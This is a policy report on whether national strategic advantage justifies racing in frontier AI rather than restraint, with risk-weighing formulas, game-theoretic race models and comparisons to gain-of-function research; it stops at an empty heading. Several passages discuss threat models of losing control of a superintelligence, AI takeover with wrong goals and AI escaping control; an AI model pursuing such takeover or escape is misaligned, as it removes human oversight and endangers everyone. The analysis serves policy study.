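# National strategic advantage as an argument against unilateral restraint in frontier AI

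## The argument and the terms it uses

Governments that consider slowing or regulating the most capable AI systems repeatedly face the objection that AI will decide which countries are rich and militarily strong, so a country that restrains its own developers gives that power to a rival that doesn't. In American politics, the rival is nearly always China. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. President Donald Trump replied a day later that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

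This report calls the objection "the strategic argument". One could use it to defend any dangerous activity that a rival might also take up. The closest comparison is research on dangerous pathogens, where the US government instead chose restraint and banned federal funding for some of the work in 2026.

### Frontier AI and gain-of-function research

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that models could barely produce a sensible line of code four years earlier, and that they now write most of the code at the big AI companies. He expects large benefits from them, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. He also warns in *We Must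 Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people may lose control of AI systems, that criminals and terrorists may use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that economies may suffer serious disruption. AI now does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, and he fears that progress could outpace anyone's ability to understand the result.

Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent, such as a virus, new or stronger properties. Much of it is routine, but the disputed kind makes a pathogen more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread or evade immunity. In the best-known case, in 2011, teams under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that passed through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. An accident or theft involving such a pathogen could start a pandemic. Defenders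 of the work say that it shows which mutations to watch for in wild viruses and lets vaccine makers start earlier. Critics answer that safer experiments would yield most of the same knowledge, that a virus may evolve differently in nature than in the laboratory, and that few public-health decisions have ever depended on the results.

### Weighing risk against benefit

Weighing risk against benefit means estimating how likely and how bad each possible harm is, and how likely and how good each possible benefit is, then comparing the two. Both sides of the comparison need a baseline, which is what one assumes would happen if nobody carried out the activity. For example, if a safer experiment would have produced the same knowledge anyway, that knowledge does not count as a benefit of the dangerous experiment.

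A strategic advantage is a gain in one state's economic or military power relative to its rivals, so one side's gain is by definition the other's loss. It is easily confused with benefits that countries can share. A cure for a disease, for example, helps patients wherever they can get it, and it is worth no less to Americans because Chinese patients have it too. If AI raised output by a tenth in both the United States and China, both countries would be richer, but neither would gain an advantage over the other. Conversely, Mateusz points out in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis that an arms race may leave both rivals worse off, even when one has gained power over the other.

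Amodei's September essay appeals to both sorts. The cures are for everyone, but he also recommends his plan because it would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", which only one country can have.

### Who holds back, and on what terms

A firm that slows down alone loses ground to other firms. A government can solve that problem within its borders by passing a law that binds every firm, but no comparable authority binds governments. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". The first claim depends on how close the competitors are. It is a reason for one firm not to stop alone, but it is not a reason to oppose a law that stops them all. The second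 claim depends on what foreign governments want and are able to do.

Unilateral restraint means slowing, limiting or stopping an activity without any promise that rivals will do the same. Under matched restraint, each side holds back only while the other does, and each has some way to check that the other is complying. A single measure can be both. An American law that capped the pace of every American developer would be matched restraint for OpenAI, since its domestic competitors would face the same cap, but unilateral restraint for the United States, since the law would not bind foreign developers.

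People who want to slow AI differ on which of these they mean. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" for limits "either just in the US, or internationally". Amodei's plan has a step at each level. First, Anthropic lets outside evaluators work inside the company, whether or not others follow. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

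The strategic argument applies to unilateral restraint by a state, not to restraint that its rival matches. However, someone who expects the rival to cheat will regard a treaty as unilateral restraint in effect.

### The four premises

Stated in full, with "we" standing for the speaker's own country, the argument runs:

1. Frontier AI will decide economic and military power.
2. A rival will go on developing it whatever we do.
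3. Restraint would cost us the lead.
4. Losing the lead is worse than the risk that restraint would reduce.

Therefore we should not hold back alone.

The argument depends on all four premises. If AI were one industry among many, losing the lead would be a minor loss. If the rival would stop when we did, we could hold back and keep our position. If restraint delayed us by only a few weeks, we could gain the safety and still keep the lead. And if the danger were grave enough, it would be worth giving up the lead to avoid it.

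Speakers seldom lay this out in order. Usually they assert one or two of the premises and leave listeners to supply the rest.

Republicans and Democrats both accept the first. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said in May 2025 that the winner of the AI race "will dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily", in an interview headlined *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had made a similar claim that January, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable chatbot. He said in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts* that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind "economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally, everywhere". The White House claims on its page for the *AI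 Action Plan* that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap "broad economic and security benefits".

Cruz states the premise that rivals will go on regardless this way: "AI is coming whether you like it or not." The Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* records him saying this at two press events and adding that the question was therefore which nation wins. Mateusz quotes Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who said in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". Much depends on the words "whatever we do". Mateusz observes that advocates of racing commonly expect China to race regardless of what the United States does, and conclude that diplomacy is not worth trying. On a milder reading, the rival goes on if we stop and ask for nothing in return. That would still count against unilateral restraint, but it would leave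 room for a bargain.

The claim that restraint slows a country's AI development is the part of the argument that applies most directly to domestic regulation. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), Cruz said that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that one "peril" of regulating AI was that "you slow down American industry" and somebody else, perhaps China, makes faster progress. Lobbyists made the same point when Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, quotes one lobbyist who said that a state-by-state system "will only slow us down", and advertisements for the moratorium that warned "we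 can't let China get the upper hand".

Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the plainest statement of the fourth premise in a January 2026 memorandum from the Department of War (2026), where he told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend for it. Hegseth was writing about how fast the armed forces should adopt AI, not about limits on the companies that build it, but the argument relies on the same comparison. Debaters at Harvard's Belfer Center applied this comparison to legislation. According to the center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, one team held that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk, so the United States must not slow down while it waits for proper laws.

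People who agree on the premises can still disagree on policy. Schumer used his speech to ask for legislation and investment. Amodei accepts much of the argument, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejects stopping or pausing AI, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he proposes speed limits to slow it down.

### Military, economic and democratic versions

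What the winner is supposed to win varies with the speaker.

In the military version, the advantage is superiority in war. Its strongest form is a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". Mateusz notes that advocates of racing rarely use the term, but he thinks they mean the same thing when they write of "robust military superiority" (Amodei) or "decisive economic and military advantage" (Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee). A weaker form is an edge in ordinary military competition, such as the one Hegseth seeks by updating systems faster than an enemy can adapt. The difference matters to the fourth premise because a country that loses an ordinary edge may win it back, while a country whose rival holds a decisive advantage may never get the chance. According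 to Mateusz, talk of an AI race was ambiguous between the two forms for years, and the stronger one became prominent only in 2024.

The economic version of the argument is about growth, investment and jobs. After a Senate forum on AI, Schumer reported in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks* that many speakers expected China to become the world's largest economy if it took the lead. Townhall, a conservative news site, quoted Cruz in June 2026 as putting the prize at "trillions and trillions of dollars of investment and millions of jobs". These prizes differ somewhat, because jobs are worth having however well China does, while only one country can have the largest economy.

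The third version is that democracies must lead. Cruz said at the same press events that whichever nation wins, "that nation's values are going to be reflected in AI", and that under China, AI would become a tool of surveillance and control. Company heads often use this version. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), collects several examples. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". In 2025, OpenAI asked the government for policies to ensure that American-led AI prevails over "autocratic, authoritarian AI".

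Here the argument treats a relative gain as a benefit to everyone, on the grounds that people elsewhere will also be better off if the right countries lead. This requires a further assumption, which Mateusz calls the "beneficial US hegemony thesis", that it would be good for the United States to gain a decisive advantage first. The argument's "we" also tends to expand from one country to an alliance.

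The military and economic versions of the argument apply just as well with the countries swapped. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 that China must occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", and finds a comparable dynamic in Beijing. He adds that the Party's deliberations are opaque and that it has loosened AI rules only narrowly, keeping its censorship and security requirements.

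### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

Most people who make the strategic argument in Washington want lighter regulation at home. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University and opposes this policy, named it the "Regulation Sacrifice", meaning that states give up safety oversight to win the AI race. By his account, its supporters think every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from early oversight. They would therefore, in Abiri's phrase, "win first and tidy up later", putting off regulation until they have an unassailable lead.

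This goes further than concluding that a country should not hold back alone, since someone can oppose a national pause and still want rules. In May 2025, Altman asked senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". If such regulation exists, his request is hard to reconcile with giving up oversight altogether.

Abiri holds that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only on three assumptions, which overlap with the four premises.

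| Abiri's assumption | What it asserts | Nearest premise |
|---|---|---|
| Durable lead | A burst of deregulated speed can become a lasting gap that rivals cannot quickly close | 1: frontier AI will decide power |
| Low drag | Safety rules cost enough time or money to matter, so removing them brings a real gain in speed | 3: restraint would cost us the lead |
| Net strategic benefit | Reaching the frontier first adds more security than fast, lightly governed deployment takes away | 4: losing the lead is worse than the risk |

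The match is loosest in the top row, where premise 1 is about how much AI matters and Abiri's assumption is about how long a lead in it lasts. A lead that lasts for decades could still decide little, and Abiri allows that the sacrifice might be rational if a lead of only a year decided a great deal. Low drag is narrower than premise 3, since he has in mind licensing, mandatory testing and disclosure rules. Those may or may not slow a developer down, whereas a pause does.

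None of Abiri's three assumptions corresponds to Premise 2. He took the Regulation Sacrifice on its own terms and set aside whether cooperation with rivals would be preferable, so establishing whether his assumptions hold would not settle what China would do if the United States held back.

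## How a strategic benefit changes the weighing of risks

The fourth premise compares the loss a country suffers when a rival pulls ahead with the loss everybody suffers in a catastrophe. Ordinary risk assessment does not include rivals. Suppose a government is deciding whether to go ahead with a dangerous project. Let B be the project's benefit, L the loss in a catastrophe, and p the chance that the project causes one. If there is no rival, the project is worth its risk when B is greater than L × p.

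To account for a rival, let q be the chance that it continues its project if the home country holds back, r the chance that the project then causes a catastrophe, and D the loss to the home country if the rival leads alone. B, L and D can be measured in any common unit.

If the home country holds back, it loses D with probability q. Going ahead avoids that expected loss, so qD counts as a benefit of the project, alongside B. The rival also exposes the world to some risk of catastrophe even if the home country does nothing. How much the home project adds to that risk depends on how the two projects' risks combine.

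### Risks that add and risks that replace each other

Risks add when each party's activity brings its own chance of disaster. Two laboratories that store the same lethal virus are a simple case, because either may have a leak, and closing one of them removes one source of leaks. If the home country holds back, the chance of a catastrophe is qr. If it goes ahead, the world escapes only if neither project goes wrong, and the chance of that is (1 − p)(1 − qr), provided the two failures are independent. The chance of catastrophe therefore goes from qr to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − qr), a rise of p(1 − qr). Going ahead is better only when

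B + qD > Lp(1 − qr)

The term in brackets is a small correction for cases in which the rival would have caused the catastrophe anyway. If r is a few per cent, the home country is responsible for nearly all of p, even if it is certain that the rival will continue.

Risks replace each other when only the first party to succeed creates the danger. Suppose the first superintelligent AI (one that far exceeds people at almost every mental task) would either be safe and prevent any unsafe successor, or be unsafe and cause the catastrophe itself. The world then runs a single risk, that of whoever gets there first. If the home country goes ahead and wins, the chance of catastrophe is p. If it holds back, the chance is qr. The rise is p − qr, and going ahead is better only when

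B + qD > L(p − qr)

This subtraction can remove most of the danger from the comparison. When the rival is certain to go on (q = 1) and exactly as careful (r = p), the right-hand side is zero, however bad the catastrophe would be. If the rival is certain to go on and is more careless, the right-hand side is negative, and going ahead makes the world safer. Developers rely on this second case when they say that careful people should build dangerous AI before careless people do.

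Both formulas assume that B and D are the same size whether or not a catastrophe follows, and the replacing version also assumes that the home country wins if it goes ahead. A country that may lose even at full speed avoids less of D than that formula implies.

### Two invented examples

The first example is AI, with made-up numbers: B = 100, L = 5,000, D = 100, p and r both 5%, and q = 80%. The second is a laboratory that wants to make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. A pandemic would be as bad as the AI catastrophe, so L is again 5,000, but it is much less likely, with p and r both 0.1%. The gains are also much smaller (B = 1, D = 2), and the rival is as likely as not to go on (q = 50%).

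| Case | Gain from going ahead | Added expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, risks add | 100 + 0.8 × 100 = 180 | 5,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.04) = 240 | Hold back |
| AI, risks replace each other | 180 | 5,000 × (0.05 − 0.04) = 50 | Go ahead |
| Laboratory, risks add | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 5,000 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 5 | Hold back |

With no rival, the AI project would fail the test, since its benefit of 100 is less than its expected loss of 250. With a rival, it passes only if the risks replace each other. In that case it passes even if the strategic prize, D, is zero, because the benefit of 100 still exceeds the added expected loss of 50. The argument therefore relies on the claim that the rival would go on anyway, and a critic who disputes only the value of leading has not refuted it.

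The two AI cases also differ in how much the rival's intentions matter. If the risks replace each other, going ahead is the better choice only if q is above about 43%. If the risks add, the home country should hold back even when the rival is certain to go ahead, because the gain is then 200 and the added loss is still 237.5. Going ahead would then be better only if the prize were bigger, with D above 137.5.

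In the laboratory case, the benefit D would have to be about four times as large to justify the work. Even if the risks replaced each other, the added loss would be 2.5, which is more than the gain of 2.

Which formula fits frontier AI depends on the danger. Misuse looks additive, because a second country's model would give criminals a second source of help with a biological weapon. Losing control of the first superintelligence is the best candidate for a risk that replaces another. A philosophy teacher's 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, takes this view and assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that the danger depends only on who wins. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the most competent people in every kind of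 mental work. Besides a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, it lists misuse by whoever controls AGI, a war to stop a rival from getting it, a run of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Several of these, it adds, could happen long after somebody has built the first AGI safely. To that extent, a second developer adds danger whoever wins.

### When one number swamps the others

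Anyone who says that "whoever wins AI wins" is putting a very large value on D without giving a figure. If D is large enough, evidence about safety cannot change the decision. In the additive AI example, with D at 100, the home country should go ahead if p is below 3.75% and hold back if it is above, so a test that moved the estimate of p from 5% to 3% would change the decision. If D is 1,000, the threshold rises to about 19%. At 6,000, going ahead is better even if a catastrophe is certain.

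Setting D at 6,000 when L is 5,000 implies that a world led by the rival is worse than the catastrophe. Some people may believe that, but someone who never compares D with L can commit to it without noticing. D should also be an average over the possible outcomes of the rival's lead, weighted by their probability. If domination would be a loss of 6,000, but a rival that led alone would have only a 5% chance of achieving it, domination contributes 300 to D. The actual chance depends on whether a lead in AI would be decisive.

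A government may accept a terrible risk of losing control of AI even if it thinks a rival's dominance would be no worse. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes a hypothetical United States that is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and it considers Chinese military dominance as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead despite the 10% risk to human survival, because it considers the 20% risk of Chinese dominance worse.

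A vast L dominates the other numbers in the same way. If L includes every future generation, one might set it at 5 million, and then a p of one in ten thousand outweighs everything on the other side of the additive example. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said of the fear that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere that it was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk the end of mankind. They call this an extreme position. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the physicists' calculations before the test showed that p was small. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI, so estimates of p rest largely on opinion. In surveys that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) draws on, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction or a permanent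 loss of control.

A vast L also does not always favour restraint. Where risks replace each other, the choice then depends only on whether p is larger than qr. With p at 5% and q at 80%, holding back is better if the rival's own risk, r, is 5%, and going ahead is better if it is 7%. So even when L is enormous, the choice can depend on a difference of two percentage points between guesses about the two countries' safety.

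### How racing changes the risk itself

So far p has been fixed, but in a race developers partly choose it, because they can go faster by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' safety levels don't affect that probability, so these are risks that replace each other.

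Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. The cut also adds a little risk in the one case out of n (the number of teams) in which the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance, at s = μ/(en), or stay at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity (e), and rises with μ, because skill then matters more relative to recklessness.

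With μ = 2 and maximal enmity, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about the teams' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, as does a leader that sees a close competitor, while teams that know nothing have to choose a safety level that makes sense on average. But when enmity is low and capability matters little relative to safety, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be one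 of the weak teams that gamble. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can undermine the trust that an agreement needs.

The fourth premise should therefore use the value of p that applies in a race. A government will underestimate p if it bases its estimate on how its developers work when no rival is close behind. A larger D also raises p, because each side will give up more safety to win when losing is worse.

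### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think an AI race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give this version of it, in which the home country's payoff comes first:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
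| **Home holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Home races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing gives the home country 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both sides therefore race and get 2 each. A promise to stop does little to change this, because each side has a reason to break it.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and use these numbers:

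| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Home holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Home races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is still the best response to a rival that races. But if the rival holds back, the home country would rather hold back too, so an agreement can last as long as each side believes the other is keeping it.

Which table is right depends on the size of the danger. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) calculate where one game becomes the other. They take the increase in a country's chance of coming first if it alone speeds up, and multiply it by the difference in value between first and second place. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the result is greater than the shared harm from a dangerous AI, and in a stag hunt if it is smaller. For example,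 if speeding up raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and first place is worth 100 more than second, the switch comes at a shared harm of 20.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the threshold as a chance of disaster. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a stag hunt once that chance is above 10%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose (D). Nobody loses when both sides hold back, so D doesn't affect whether they would prefer to keep a bargain. A large D is a reason not to hold back alone, but people who offer it as a reason not to negotiate are confusing unilateral with matched restraint.

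The payoff for holding back alone affects how much assurance each side needs. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, the home country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the rival will too. If the payoff for holding back alone drops from 0 to −100, the home country needs to be about 93% sure that the rival will hold back.

Both games assume that once the rival races, holding back achieves nothing. In the RAND model, one country's haste is enough to cause all of the shared harm, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second country's haste made a catastrophe more likely. The philosophy teacher explains in a comment under his post that if a loser's AI can also cause the disaster, holding back is better for each side over some range of risk, whatever the other does. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General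 Intelligence*, another RAND publication, likewise finds that cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel and colleagues find that a country can have reason to pause alone even though, in their model, only the winner's safety matters. They assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and that states pursue their own interest. For two equally capable countries in a winner-take-all race, with little doubt about how to build a superintelligence, their formulas imply that a country should pause if its rival does once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. For it to pause while the rival races, that ratio must reach about 8.9. A country with a clear lead, one that would win an even race 88% of the time, should pause alone at a ratio of about 1.4, though the country behind it would then try to overtake.

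In Roussel and colleagues' model, however, a country gives up rather little by pausing. It can still win, and does so about 18% of the time when the rivals are equal. That fits a policy of careful development better than a ban, which would leave the country no chance of winning.

### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman argue that it is a mistake to treat D, L and p as separate numbers, as the formulas do, and raise D without changing the others. They say a race to superintelligence makes sense only if the first state to build one gets a decisive military advantage, and only if states are rational and know this. They accept both assumptions and show how much danger follows from them.

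The first danger is war. A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so every nuclear power would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence. Such a power might attack the data centres before the project was complete, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the conflict limited. Rivals that didn't understand what was at stake might not attack, but they wouldn't be racing either. The leader could try to keep the project secret, but a project that size is hard to hide. Rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but that implies a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety. If rivals can steal the technology they will keep up, and preventing the theft gives them more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the related point that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan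 more likely to turn into a war.

If an AI system able to overwhelm a great power's armed forces escaped control, it would threaten the country that built it as well. A decisive lead also requires AI to improve very fast, because with slow progress others would catch up or intervene. But fast progress leaves the least time to learn how to control the system.

Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. An American project meant to defend democracy could therefore end democracy in the United States.

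Anyone who sets D very high in the formulas must also set L and p high, and must add a risk of war that neither formula includes. This is a good argument against the common habit of assuming dramatic AI capabilities when estimating the benefit but modest ones when estimating the danger. Katzke and Futerman accept that it doesn't apply to someone who wants an ordinary economic or military edge, but that person can't claim an enormous D either. False beliefs are enough to cause a war, because governments act on what they think a rival's project can do. Mateusz thinks that if both sides race for a decisive advantage that is out of reach, they could end up in something like the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

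The best reply is that a country can agree that a race is disastrous and still be right to run in it. In a stag hunt, racing is the best response to a rival that races, so Katzke and Futerman have made a case for an agreement, not for stopping alone. Tan (2025) goes further in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, an economic model of when to deploy a dangerous technology. Tan argues that once a race is under way, the catastrophe would hit both countries whichever of them caused it, so the harm counts against waiting as well as deploying and cancels out when a country compares the two. Each country then deploys even when it expects a loss overall. A worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at a loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region".

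Tan contrasts this with the RAND model, where the countries choose before the race has begun. A simple version of the same cancellation occurs in the formula for risks that replace each other, where L disappears only when both q = 1 and p = r. If the risks add instead, L stays in the comparison even when the rival is certain to go on, because holding back still removes one source of danger. Tan shows how bad things get if a country's restraint can't lower the total risk, but whether it can is the question in dispute.

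Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the assumption that the rival is certain to go on. They take no position on what a country should do if its opponent will race regardless, because they think no opponent is like that. They argue that racing signals to a rival that it must race too, while holding back makes the rival less likely to race and leaves room for diplomacy or deterrence. In the AI example with risks that replace each other, if holding back reduced q from 80% to 40%, the gain from going ahead would be 140 and the added loss 150, so the country should hold back. The reduction would have to be about that large to change the decision. Whether China would respond in this way depends on its government and cannot be determined from a model.

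### "If we don't, someone else will"

The same reasoning is a familiar moral excuse. Prince Charles allegedly defended appearing at an arms fair in Dubai by saying that if Britain didn't sell the weapons, someone else would. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* mentions this and a similar argument by Philip Hammond, a former British foreign secretary. Christensen's longer paper, *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument, which is that the sale leaves the regime's victims no worse off than they would have been without it.

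The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. The Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), opens with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Rejecting utilitarianism, the view that only consequences matter, isn't enough to dismiss his argument, because every moral theory should give some weight to whether an act makes a difference, as MacAskill (2014) observes in a paper on choosing a career.

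Glover separates acts that make no difference from acts that make a very small one. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of teaching notes on the paper, retells his example of a hundred bandits who raid a village at lunchtime. Each bandit takes one bean from every villager's plate of a hundred. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm, which comes to one whole lunch, and calls this the principle of divisibility.

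When risks add, a country that contributes its own 5% chance of catastrophe does harm even if other countries contribute theirs, and their contributions don't excuse it. "Someone else will" is an excuse only if the other party would act instead, so that the total risk stays the same. A weapons scientist may be right to say this if his laboratory has one vacancy and many applicants. The argument is weaker for a country, because few countries can build frontier AI and the one that takes its place may be slower or more careful.

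An act that seems to make no difference can still have effects by influencing other people. Glover calls these cases spirals. When a political party loses votes, it looks hopeless and loses more, so a vote for it can matter even when it can't win. A country's decision to go ahead can work the same way if it persuades others that restraint is hopeless. Glover also considers whether it is unfair not to do one's part. He replies that when someone stops helping to push a car, the others have to push harder, but not voting burdens nobody. Pomona College's notes include the objection that unfairness may be wrong even when it burdens nobody.

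Finally, both formulas treat a catastrophe as equally bad whoever causes it. Many people don't think this way about killing. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, Jim can shoot one villager or watch a captain shoot that villager and nineteen more, and people who think he should shoot still feel that it matters who pulls the trigger. A government that feels the same about catastrophes should give extra weight to the risk it creates. A modest extra weight can change the answer. In the AI example with risks that replace each other, holding back becomes the better choice once the government counts a disaster it causes as slightly more than one and a half times as bad as one caused abroad.

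## Whether a lead in AI would be decisive and would last

The premise that frontier AI will decide economic and military power is true only if a lead gives its holder a great deal of power and lasts long enough for the holder to use that power.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether the first project to build a superintelligent AI would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for world domination. His answer depends mainly on how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before any competitor has begun, because competitors are seldom that few days or weeks behind. If it takes decades, several projects will make the transition at the same time and none will get far enough ahead. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen.

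A lead is decisive only if it lasts longer than rivals need to catch up or interfere. The atomic bomb shows how hard this standard is to meet. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, but it did not dominate the Soviet Union, which tightened its hold on Eastern Europe during that time. America had few bombs at first, and its government was unwilling to use them to start another war.

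### From a better model to national power

Amodei calls AI that would change the balance of power a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at ten to a hundred times human speed and runs as millions of copies. A state with sole use of it would gain a second scientific establishment, larger and faster than its existing one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, expects AI of roughly this kind by 2028 and describes several ways it would increase national power.

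The most important feedback loop is in AI research itself. More chips allow more experiments, which produce better methods and better models, and those models then do more of the research. Suppose two labs are six months apart, and research becomes ten times faster once a lab's models reach a certain level. In the six months before the second lab reaches that level, the first makes five years' worth of progress at the old pace. Its lead in ability can therefore grow much larger even if its lead in time stays at six months.

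The example assumes that the second lab learns nothing from the first in the meantime, and that AI speeds up research faster than discoveries become harder to make. Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to the resources put into it. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a post for the research group Forethought, Avi Parrack (2026) estimates that a lab with 3.5 times as much compute (computing power) as a competitor might do research 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5.

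Cyber operations are the best-documented route. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. But attackers cannot exploit a flaw that has been repaired, so the first holder's advantage lasts only until defenders have similar tools and have used them to repair their software.

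AI could also improve weapons and intelligence work. The Chinese armed forces already buy commercial models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic expects a state to be able to field a new capability in targeting or swarm control "in weeks, not years", and expects AI to shorten research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. Weeks is plausible for software, but a state that uses AI to design a better missile quickly still has to test it, manufacture it and train people to fire it. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the general point that factors such as slow experiments and human institutions limit how much intelligence can speed up progress.

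Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells frontier models and recommends policies that would hold back its Chinese competitors. Even so, it claims less in its paper than the politicians who talk about winning. It objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and predicts "an ongoing contest for advantage". That describes an ordinary strategic advantage, though perhaps a very large one. The paper's lead of 12 to 24 months is a forecast of what the United States could have by 2028 if it enforced tighter controls on chips and stopped Chinese firms from copying American models. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the actual lead was "at least several months".

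### Invention and adoption

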